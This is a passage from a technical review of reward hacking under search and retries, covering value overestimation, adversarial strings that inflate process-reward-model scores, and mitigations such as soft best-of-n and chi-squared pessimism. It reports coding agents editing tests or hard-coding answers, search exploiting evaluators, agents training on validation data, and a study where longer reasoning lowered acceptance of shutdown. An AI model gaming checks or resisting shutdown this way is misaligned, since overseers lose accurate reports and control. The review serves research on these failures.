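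The planner chooses every action the robot tries, but the value function learns to predict the results of following the policy. It must therefore estimate the value of actions that the policy would take and the planner would not. The robot rarely tries these actions, so it rarely collects the experience that would correct any overestimates. The planner then uses the inflated values to compare the ends of its plans.

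*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's estimated values with the returns its policy actually earned. The overestimate was 15% on a simple hopping task with 4 action dimensions, 231% on a simulated dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61. The paper also proves that planning several steps ahead makes the system less dependent on accurate values than a policy that takes the highest-valued action. The guaranteed reduction is small, though. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a three-step plan, the dependence is multiplied by about 0.98.

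Their remedy adds a training term that rewards the policy for taking actions the planner would take. This greatly reduced the overestimates and more than doubled the average return on a suite of humanoid locomotion tasks. On seven tasks from another suite, the average gain was slight but significant on the dog tasks. On two tasks, a policy trained only to imitate the planner did nearly as well, so staying close to the planner's data seems to account for most of the benefit.

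Lin and colleagues considered constraining the planner instead, but decided against it because it would limit exploration. Their penalty keeps the trained policy and the search close to each other, but it doesn't limit how far either can move from a trusted starting point. It works in robotics partly because the robot keeps collecting real outcomes for the actions its planner chooses. A language model that searches against a fixed reward model isn't corrected this way unless developers label the selected answers and retrain.

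Later work varies how closely the policy should follow the planner. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) controls this with a single coefficient that covers several earlier methods. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) keeps the penalty from Lin and colleagues and also changes what the value function learns and how the planner values the end of a plan, on the view that aligning the policy alone is not enough.

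The errors can also be underestimates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value function on the actions of a much stronger policy. A version trained without the planner greatly underestimated these actions and gave nearly the same value to every episode. A version trained with the planner still underestimated them, but by much less. Search during training can therefore improve a scorer by adding better actions to its training data, but it can leave the scorer unreliable on actions that the search doesn't choose.

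### How easily step scorers break

For language models, the step scorer is often a process reward model. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models for mathematics: two Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Rewording a solution without changing its logic barely changed the scores. Inserting a false assumption should have lowered them sharply, and on average it lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. The team then searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On problems not used in the search, the best string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. It raised the larger model's score only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's score fell slightly.

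Qwen's scorer resisted these strings, but reinforcement learning still exploited it. The team trained a small language model to maximize each scorer's reward on competition problems. With Qwen's scorer, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. This earned full reward because Qwen's model detects the first wrong step, and a sentence without mathematics contains none.

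Optimizing against the smaller Skywork model raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the trained policy's solutions removed 43% of the gain in reward, so nearly half of the gain came from style. The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1.5-billion-parameter policy could solve almost none of these problems to begin with.

Tiwari and colleagues did not test tree search. Unlike reinforcement learning, tree search can't make the policy more likely to produce empty answers during training, and it can only choose among steps that the policy proposes. But if it ranks partial answers by their lowest step score, as the team did with Qwen, adding a step can never raise an answer's score. Answers made of vague steps with no checkable claims would then tend to outrank real attempts with one doubtful line.

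On most tasks, nobody can measure how wrong a step scorer is. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that makes this possible. A language model explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that decided it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and compute the true reward for every explanation.

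They then trained 4-billion-parameter models against deliberately weakened verifiers. One rewarded any explanation whose named features were enough to determine the decision, even if it also named unnecessary ones. Training on this proxy raised the proxy reward to 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three determined the decision. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871.

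Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The verifier that ignored padding had an error of 0.208. If a step scorer made errors at that rate while a search chose between two candidates at each of 20 steps, it would choose the worse one about four times per answer. Verifiers with wrong scores but nearly correct rankings did little harm, which suggests that such scores may also do little harm in a search that only compares candidates at the same step. Monte-Carlo tree search also weighs the scores against the prior, so errors in the size of the scores can matter.

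For the same selection error, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. A replication on a second software implementation found a difference in the same direction, with a ratio of 3.2 and an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The size of the damage did not replicate, though. The verifier that ignored padding reduced true reward by 0.218 in the original runs and by 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replications. All of this damage came from training, so the experiment identifies verifiers that are risky to optimize but doesn't measure how quickly a search would exploit them.

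In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) looked for such exploitation during search and mostly did not find it. Their agent proposes a machine-learning program, explains its design choices, and revises the proposal over 16 to 19 rounds. The verifier makes changes that go against the agent's reasons, for instance by removing a feature the agent called important, and checks whether accuracy drops. The verifier's score is an average over the agent's claims, so an agent could raise it by stating only its safest claim.

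The team measured the pressure on the verifier as its average contribution to the search objective divided by the spread in accuracy between proposals. This ratio was below 0.09 in the normal configuration, and they raised it to about 42 on one task and about 64 on another. The number of claims didn't fall significantly on any of the six tasks. A different search rule with up to 38 rounds gave the same result. But the agent cut its claims by 18% to 35% on four tasks when told to state fewer.

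Lee and colleagues call their null result "largely structural" and don't treat it as evidence that the verifier is robust. The agent's feedback never included the number of claims, and the search was short. Their verifier also tests some claims jointly, so deleting one might not raise the score.

The result changed when the agent could query the verifier up to four times before committing to a proposal. On four of the six tasks, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, although most of these changes were within the noise between repeated runs. On one task, the verifier's score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016, perhaps partly because the scoring rules treat small programs differently. Tree search has this kind of access by design, since it gets each candidate's score before committing to one.

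### Searching for the highest possible score

A search can judge a partial answer by scoring its completions instead of using a step scorer. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* describes a method that generates several 100-token openings and completes each one several times. It fits the upper tail of a bell curve to each opening's highest scores, then predicts the best score the opening would reach with a much larger budget. It uses all the remaining draws to complete the opening with the highest prediction.

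For normally distributed scores, the paper proves that this method with a large enough budget of N draws scores at least as well as best-of-N^(1+γ). The exponent γ is largest, at 1/8, when openings differ from one another as much as completions of the same opening do. At that γ, 1,000 draws are worth at least about 2,400 independent ones, if the result already holds at that budget. This multiplier is far smaller than the one for selecting at 20 separate steps, because the method selects only once before the final answer.

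In tests on 30 competition problems with a 1-billion-parameter model and 1,000 draws per problem, the best reward-model scores from tree search added up to 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-n. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the paper claims that tree search matched best-of-1,000 with half the budget. But it gives the best-of-1,000 total as 247.1 in one place and 337.9 in another, so the size of that gain is uncertain. All of these totals are reward-model scores and don't measure how many answers were correct.

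The method also favours openings with widely spread scores, and reward-model errors can cause that spread. Suppose completions of one opening have accurate scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Completions of a second opening have a mean true quality of 0 with the same standard deviation, but errors widen the standard deviation of their scores to 1.5. The predicted best score in 1,000 draws is 4.24 for the first opening and 4.86 for the second, so the search picks the second. Its highest-scoring answer has an average true quality of 2.16, compared with 4.24 for the first opening. Choosing by average score would have avoided this mistake, but in the paper's tests it produced a much lower reward-model score than choosing by the predicted tail (61.5 compared with 91.2 at 500 draws). The paper leaves errors in the reward model to future work.

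Its proofs assume independent completions from each opening, and most current proofs about selection make a similar assumption about complete answers. In a deeper tree, candidates share earlier steps that the scorer chose, so they may also share whatever error made those steps look good. The chain rule still holds, because it allows each step to depend on the ones before it. But the limits on harm or error for n independent answers do not carry over, so a developer can't use them to choose a safe depth or width for a tree.

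## Do repeated attempts and long reasoning add pressure of the same kind?

Best-of-n and tree search compare candidates by a score. A system that retries until a check passes returns the first output that passes, without comparing candidates. A model that reasons at length may have only its own judgment of each idea, with no outside check.

| Method | What the system rejects | KL divergence from the reference policy |
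|---|---|---|
| Independent retries | outputs that fail the check | exact formula |
| Retries with feedback | failed outputs, and approaches that the error messages discourage | an upper bound, usually far too high |
| One long chain of reasoning | ideas that the model itself judges to be wrong | computable word by word for the whole text |

### Retries without feedback

Suppose each attempt starts fresh and passes the check with probability p. The system stops at the first pass, or returns its last attempt after n failures. It then returns a passing output with probability P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and its divergence from the policy that wrote the attempts is

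KL = P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln[(1 − P)/(1 − p)]

If each attempt passes with probability p = 10%, the probability P that at least one of ten attempts passes is 65%. The divergence is then 0.89 nats, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10 on a finely graded score. With no limit on attempts, the divergence rises to ln(1/p), which is the 2.30-nat ceiling calculated earlier for a pass-or-fail verifier.

A loop without a limit therefore moves the policy farthest on the prompts where outputs pass least often. On a prompt where half the outputs pass, it takes two attempts on average and moves the policy 0.69 nats. In the earlier example where 99% of the passing outputs are wrong, it takes about 990 attempts on average and moves the policy 6.9 nats.

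With a pass-or-fail check, training and retries don't necessarily compound as they do with a graded score. The KL-penalized solution multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of passing outputs stay the same as under the reference policy. Retrying until an output passes therefore gives the same distribution with or without training, and training only reduces the number of attempts needed.

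Real training may change the ratio of correct outputs to loophole outputs. Suppose 9% of the reference policy's outputs are correct and 1% pass through a loophole. Retrying until an output passes returns a loophole output 10% of the time. If the loophole is easier to learn, and training raises both kinds of output to 30% each, retrying returns a loophole output half the time.

Retries can also help less than their number suggests. On *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 machine-learning competitions for AI agents, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If every competition had offered the same 16.9% chance, eight independent attempts would have reached 77%. The successes were probably concentrated in competitions that the model could already do. The eight-attempt score is also a pass@k score, so it assumes a perfect selector.

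### Retries that use the check's feedback

When each new attempt starts from the last one's error message, the feedback changes which outputs the model proposes, so n attempts can make an output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw without feedback.

In an invented example, a faulty test expects the answer 3 where the correct answer is 2. Without seeing the test, the model writes a program that returns 3 in that one case once in 100,000 attempts, so ten independent attempts have a 0.01% chance of producing at least one such program. If the error message from the first attempt shows the expected value, and the model then adds a special case to return 3 in 5% of its attempts, the next nine attempts have a 37% chance of producing at least one.

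A developer can still put an upper limit on the divergence. Let h be the history of earlier attempts and error messages behind the returned answer y. By the log-sum inequality,

KL ≤ average of ln[ π(y | h) / π₀(y) ] + ln(average number of attempts)

The first term compares the answer's probability given the history with its probability when the reference policy writes it from scratch. For independent retries of the reference policy, this term is zero, and the limit with unlimited attempts is exactly ln(1/p).

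With feedback, the limit is usually too high to be useful. Suppose the reference policy would write a particular program from scratch with a natural log-probability of −150. A model that changes one line of an existing draft may produce the same program with a log-probability of −5. That answer alone contributes 145 nats, even though the program might have been an ordinary first attempt.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, instead count how much the feedback can reveal. They study agents that design machine-learning models and test them on a validation set, meaning examples set aside for comparing candidates. If the final model depends on the validation set only through one of M possible messages, and the set has n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the measured error rate differs from the true one by at most

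√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

The simplest case is picking the best of M models that the developer fixed in advance, where M has the same role as the number of draws in best-of-n. Bertran and colleagues keep M small by answering each query with one bit, which records whether the new model beat the best one so far. With 50 queries and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. On 5,000 examples, the bound at the seventh improvement is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the first model. If the agent saw each model's exact accuracy, counting the possible sequences in the same way would give a bound of about 21 points.

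The bound covers only chance error in the validation set. If the score itself has a loophole, every validation set drawn the same way shares it, and one bit can be enough to confirm that an exploit works.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents exploit faulty tests. They changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification. Any solution that passed had therefore violated the instructions, for instance by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected result.

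In the main setup, an agent could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average pass rate across the tested models from 80% to 83% on ordinary software tasks, and the average violation rate from 33% to 38% on the impossible tasks. Ten independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of a violation, would have produced at least one violation 98% of the time, so the submissions were far from independent. One likely reason is that the agents could already read and run the tests before their first submission, which gave them most of the feedback.

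In ordinary use, few tests contradict the specification. If 2% of tasks had such a test, multiple submissions would add about 2.9 points of passes on sound tasks and 0.1 points of violations on faulty ones. The gain on sound tasks may also include some violations. Zhong and colleagues checked some of the passing solutions their automated monitor had flagged on sound tasks, and most involved cheating.

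Other parts of the setup mattered much more than the number of submissions. When the agents could stop and report a faulty task, violations fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. They fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut violations to near zero but also lowered the pass rate on ordinary tasks. These are all 2025 models and their rates varied widely, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

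### Searches that overfit their evaluator

Evolutionary search combines feedback with selection. It keeps a population of candidate programs, asks a language model to modify the high-scoring ones, and scores the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this method on mathematical problems. A program can often check the answers exactly, but sometimes only approximately.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's runs, where the search exploited flaws in the evaluator. In some cases, the verifier tested a global property, such as a function being positive everywhere, at only a finite set of points. For example, cos(200πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.01 and −1 halfway between, so a check at those multiples would accept it. Other flaws came from using a cheap language model for part of the scoring.

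In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a project in algebraic geometry, AlphaEvolve searched for a function that ranks the singularities of a geometric object. Some apparently perfect scores came from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring. The researchers could catch these cases because someone who understands the problem can inspect the function. Both projects show that search can exploit the evaluator, but neither measured how often this happened.

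*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 machine-learning competitions. The system runs eight agents in parallel, each with its own GPU, and uses evolutionary search to decide which earlier solutions the agents should improve. In the full system, a separate program scores every solution on fixed data whose labels the agents can't see. One comparison let the agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores. Another kept the hidden scoring but had the agents start every solution from scratch. The table gives the average percentile on the leaderboard of human competitors, with standard errors of 3.4 to 4.3 points.

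| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, hidden scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Evolutionary search, self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent solutions, hidden scoring | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With self-reported scores, performance peaked early and then declined, as it had in earlier studies. The decline was small, and performance between 24 and 72 hours is better described as a plateau. With reliable scoring, evolutionary search was 11 points ahead of independent solutions by 72 hours. With self-reported scores, it ended 9 points below them, so reliable scoring mattered more than a more powerful search.

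Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy evaluation caused such declines, which earlier researchers had blamed on overfitting to the validation data. When agents choose their own data splits, a lucky split or a bug can give a mediocre solution an excellent score, and the search then builds on it. In one run, a bug produced perfect validation scores whatever the data, which ended all further progress. To test for true overfitting, the team compared choosing the final solution on the data that had guided the search with choosing it on data the search had never used, and found only a marginal difference. But their hidden scoring changed several things at once, including who computes the score and whether the data stay fixed, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

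Bertran and colleagues also found little overfitting in ordinary use. Their Claude Opus agents worked on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Over up to several hundred rounds, validation scores stayed close to scores on separate holdout data. Agents that received only one bit of feedback per query did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw the full score.

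The result changed when the team told agents to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. The team had deliberately made such gaps easy to produce by using small validation sets or wrong labels on several tasks. The two experiments suggest that access to the evaluator's data matters more than the number of attempts, although the second also changed the instructions.

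### Long reasoning and the KL penalty

A long chain of reasoning is still one sample from the trained policy, though it may contain a dozen candidate answers and discard most of them. By the chain rule, a developer can estimate the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies by summing the differences in their log-probabilities for each token (a word or word fragment) and averaging the sums over many texts sampled from the trained policy.

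A KL penalty on the whole text therefore covers the reasoning. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence over final answers alone can't exceed the divergence over the whole text, so the penalty also limits how far the answers can move from those the reference policy gives after its own reasoning.

The penalty doesn't cover reasoning longer than the model wrote in training, and the uncounted divergence can be large. If the two policies differ by 0.002 nats per token, a text of 2,000 tokens has a divergence of 4 nats and one of 16,000 tokens has 32. A developer who raises the reasoning budget eightfold after training may therefore raise the divergence eightfold, if the rate per token stays the same. Some systems also insert words that make the model continue when it would have stopped, so the text is no longer a plain sample from the policy.

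Reasoning-model training also doesn't always include the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence*, the study of lost diversity discussed earlier, treats training objectives with the usual KL term and those with no divergence term as equally standard. DAPO, an open training method that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, omits the term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their objectives.

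Methods without the penalty usually still limit each update, but they measure it from the previous version of the policy. Small updates can then add up to a large change, as in repeated distillation. A developer can calculate the divergence from the original policy afterwards, but nothing in training keeps it small.

### How errors change with longer reasoning

If long reasoning worked like best-of-n against a flawed score, a model that had learned to exploit scores would do so more when it reasoned for longer. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for signs of this in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned versions of each model on data in which 0% to 100% of the example answers gamed their scoring rule. They then trained a classifier to recognize the internal activations typical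 of the version trained only on gaming answers, and compared direct answers with answers given after 64 to 512 tokens of reasoning.

When 5% or 10% of the training data contained gaming, reasoning increased the hack-related activity in the Llama and Falcon models. The change was weaker or negative in Qwen. At 50% and 90%, the activity was already high without reasoning and rose little with it. Reasoning did not increase the activity in models fine-tuned only on clean data.

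Wilhelm and colleagues call their evidence correlational. Their classifier also read the reasoning text in one condition and the answer text in the other, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text, although the clean models should then show it too. They also measured internal activity, so an increase doesn't mean that more of the final answers gamed the rule.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, measured the accuracy of answers directly, on tasks they built so that longer reasoning lowers it. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant mathematical statements, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

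In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, which predicted grades best, and more to sleep and stress. This resembles a flawed proxy gaining influence under optimization, except that the proxy is the model's own judgment of what sounds relevant. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed the problem. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high regardless of reasoning length, so the failures depend on the kind of task.

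Gema and colleagues also ran 15 tests of safety-related attitudes. In one about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71–72%. Most of the other results were flat or noisy. They highlighted the shutdown test because its pattern was the clearest, but with so many combinations of model and test, a few clear trends could appear by chance. The tests also measure stated preferences, which may not predict what a model does.

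Other evidence shows that reasoning can improve behaviour. Gema and colleagues cite two OpenAI studies among the evidence that more computation at deployment generally helps. Guan and colleagues (2024) trained models to reason about a written safety policy before answering, and the models followed the policy more closely. Part of that gain came from the training, so it doesn't show that reasoning alone would have helped. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning time often made models harder to manipulate into breaking their rules, though not in every setting.

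If long reasoning acts like selection against a fixed score, it should also make errors more consistent, because stronger selection makes repeated runs converge on the same high-scoring outputs. When the score is flawed, those runs should make the same mistake each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and computed the share of the error that came from variance.

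That share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the team also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered. Setting a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing the scatter for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged.

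Scattered errors don't look like the work of a strong optimizer with the wrong goal. But Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful flaw in the reward, and they expect consistent errors to dominate where the training objective is badly specified. Their results therefore provide little evidence about models trained against an exploitable reward.

The spread of wrong answers also matters when a developer adds selection on top of long reasoning. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. A majority vote over many samples will almost always return the correct answer. But if a reward model mistakenly scores one of the twelve highest, best-of-16 returns that answer 56% of the time. Long reasoning can thus produce varied answers for a flawed reward model to select from, even if the reasoning isn't optimizing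 that model's score.

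## Can the search itself be limited, or training made to expect it?

Best-of-n has only one setting, the number of draws, which determines both how many answers the system can choose from and how far selection can move its outputs from the policy's. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of best-of-n to this double role. Some methods add a second setting that limits the selection however many outputs the system draws. Others leave the search unchanged and train the policy to suit it.

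### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(s · r), where r is the output's proxy reward and s is a setting called the inverse temperature. At s = 0 every draw is equally likely to be picked, which is the same as sampling once. As s grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive this rule by maximizing the average proxy reward plus 1/s times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the draws.

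For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that the system's divergence from the policy that supplies the draws is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−s)) )

With s = 5, this limit is 2.7 nats for 16 draws and 4.5 for 256, and it stays below 5 for any number of draws. The actual divergence can be much smaller. If the scores are proxy quantiles, then as the number of draws grows, the system approaches the policy with density proportional to exp(5u) from earlier sections. That policy is only 0.65 nats from the starting policy and makes no output more than 5.03 times as likely. Soft best-of-n with s = 5 therefore returns the one-in-1,000 flaw at most about 0.5% of the time, however many outputs it draws, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. However, the mean proxy quantile also stops rising, at 0.81.

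The method needs only the proxy scores and takes no more compute than best-of-n. But raw scores have no fixed range, so the same s can be mild on one prompt and nearly greedy on another. Aminian and colleagues therefore sampled 256 responses to each prompt and converted the scores to quantiles.

The limit on search doesn't account for how far training has already moved the policy. If training multiplied each output's probability by exp(r/β) and selection uses the same raw score, then with many draws the coefficients on r add up to 1/β + s. In the three-answer example, with β and s both at 1, the system returns the wrong answer C 52% of the time, the same rate as halving β would give. The problem is worse if selection uses quantiles measured on the trained policy's own outputs. If training has already made the top outputs 5.03 times as likely, soft selection with s = 5 multiplies their probability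 by 5.03 again, and the flaw appears in about 2.5% of answers.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with a 1-billion-parameter model and a language model as the judge of true reward. They used Beaver as the weak reward model, which also raised the unsafe rate in the safety-filter experiment described earlier. With Beaver, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. But all scores in that test were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the differences were small. With a strong reward model, scores reached about 0.85 and the case for softening was weaker. They also show that some values of s can give soft best-of-n a lower upper bound on lost reward than best-of-n, but a lower worst-case limit doesn't prove that it loses less reward.

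### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, is best-of-n with a random n. The system sets n to one plus a sample from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so it always draws at least one output, and returns the highest-scoring one. The proxy quantile u of the returned output has density (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)).

This density is very close to the exponential shape that KL-penalized training on quantiles would produce. Matching the mean quantile of the exp(5u) policy takes a μ of about 3.9, or 4.9 draws on average, and gives a divergence of 0.651 nats, compared with 0.650 for the exp(5u) policy. Khalaf and colleagues put the largest gap at 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore try out many values of the KL penalty by changing μ, without retraining the model.

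Best-of-Poisson improves on ordinary best-of-n by only about 0.02 nats at this point. It does not guard against a large μ, because the top outputs become μ + 1 times as likely. It only makes the amount of selection continuous, so that a developer can tune it finely.

HedgeTune, from the same paper, does the tuning. It takes a set of outputs that have both proxy and true scores, where the true scores may come from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every answer. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and then solves numerically for the hacking threshold. For best-of-n this is the integral condition given earlier. For soft best-of-n with a fixed number of draws, the condition is simpler:

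covariance of true reward and proxy quantile, among the selected outputs = 0

A positive covariance means a higher s would still help, and a negative one means s is already too high. If the proxy is misleading from the start, the best s is 0 and the system should sample once. In the experiment with trained reward models, soft best-of-n with a tuned s reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline.

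The true scores have to be collected only once, but the threshold depends on outputs that a random sample rarely contains. Half of the outputs that best-of-100 returns come from the top 0.7% of the ranking, and a calibration set of 1,000 outputs has only about seven from that range. If a flaw occurs in one in 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that the set contains no example of it, and the set would then give HedgeTune no basis for limiting the number of draws.

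The numerical solver also assumes a single turning point, so it could return the trough in the earlier counterexample, where true reward peaks at 6 draws and bottoms out near 170. A threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration set, so a developer who trains further has to calibrate again. Because HedgeTune maximizes an average, it does not limit divergence or the worst outcome.

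### Pessimism built into the selection

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, replaces the exponential weights with straight-line ones. Its target is the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where D is half the chi-squared divergence, or half of the coverage coefficient minus one. The solution gives each output the density ratio

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

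with the normalizing constant λ chosen so that the new probabilities sum to one. Outputs that score below λ are never returned. Above λ, the density ratio rises in proportion to the score, where the KL solution rises exponentially. Wachi and colleagues use the same weights behind a safety filter.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so the method estimates it and then samples:

1. Draw N outputs, score them and sort them by score. Find the λ for which the weights of these N outputs average 1.
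2. Compute M = (R − λ)/β, where R is the highest possible score. No weight can exceed M.
3. Draw fresh outputs one at a time and accept each with probability w/M. Return the first one accepted.
4. If none of N fresh outputs passes, return one more draw without any selection.

Suppose the first step has drawn five candidates, whose scores can range from 0 to 1. The proxy scores candidate A too high and the other four correctly.

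| Candidate | Proxy reward | True reward | Best-of-5 | Soft best-of-5, s = 5 | Chi-squared rule, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 100% | 59% | 50% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0% | 22% | 30% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

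In the last column, λ is 0.4 because that value makes the weights average 1 over the five candidates. Three scores exceed 0.4, by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing these amounts by β gives weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 1. A random pick would have an average true reward of 0.46, so best-of-5 does worse than no selection.

The two softer rules earn the same proxy reward but spread their probability differently. The soft rule keeps some weight on the worst candidates and puts more on A than the chi-squared rule does. Compared with a random pick from the five, the soft rule has the lower KL divergence (0.48 nats against 0.58), but the chi-squared rule has the lower coverage coefficient (1.90 against 2.06). The coverage coefficient sets the limit on the reward model's average error, so the chi-squared rule protects better when a developer knows only the size of that error. Neither rule helps if the setting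 is too aggressive. With β at 0.05, the chi-squared rule returns A 90% of the time.

In this example M is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the system accepts A with probability 0.83, B with 0.5 and C with 0.33. If fresh outputs score like these five, it accepts one draw in three. More draws make the estimate of λ more accurate and lower the chance that the system accepts none, which is 13% with five draws and 0.03% with twenty. More draws don't raise the density ratio, because β and the range of scores fix its limit. In best-of-n, the limit is the number of draws.

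The guarantee therefore doesn't decay with N. Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough, the method falls short of a better policy with coverage coefficient C by at most about

ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β

where ε is again the reward model's root-mean-square error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003 and the bound is 0.095, half of the 0.19 that best-of-N reached at its best number of draws. Both calculations leave out constants, so the comparison is rough. The required number of draws is also higher, at roughly 3,300 apart from a constant.

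Choosing β requires C and ε, which developers rarely know. If β is ten times too high or too low, the bound in this example rises to 0.35. Huang and colleagues also point out that true reward may still fall as N grows if it starts above the level the bound guarantees, though it can't fall below that level.

Rejection sampling would be impractical for the KL-penalized solution because its density ratios can be as large as exp(R/β). When R/β is 10, sampling could take about 22,000 draws per answer. Under the chi-squared rule, the number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to R/β.

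Huang and colleagues gave the new method and best-of-n up to 8,192 draws each from Phi-3-Mini. With the weak OASST reward model, the new method raised accuracy on grade-school math by 0.9% over a single draw, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest reward model, the new method's gain on competition math was 26.7%, compared with 21.7% for best-of-n. With the two strongest reward models on grade-school math, best-of-n was level or slightly ahead, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, since the team tuned its β but didn't tune the number of draws for best-of-n.

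Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-n did well because each answer in these tests was either right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

Like soft best-of-n, the method limits only how far search moves from the policy it samples from, so any movement from training is additional.

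### Staying close to the typical answer

Another way to limit best-of-n is to reward candidates for resembling the rest of the draws. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the output with the highest value of

r(y) + w · (average similarity of y to the n draws)

The method is called MBR-BoN. It measures the similarity of two answers by converting each to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the directions of the two embeddings. At w = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-n. At very large w it returns the answer most similar to the others on average, regardless of the reward model's scores. In the five-candidate example, suppose A's average similarity to the group is 0.4 and every other candidate's is 0.8. Then the rule picks B once w exceeds 0.5, and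 the true reward rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

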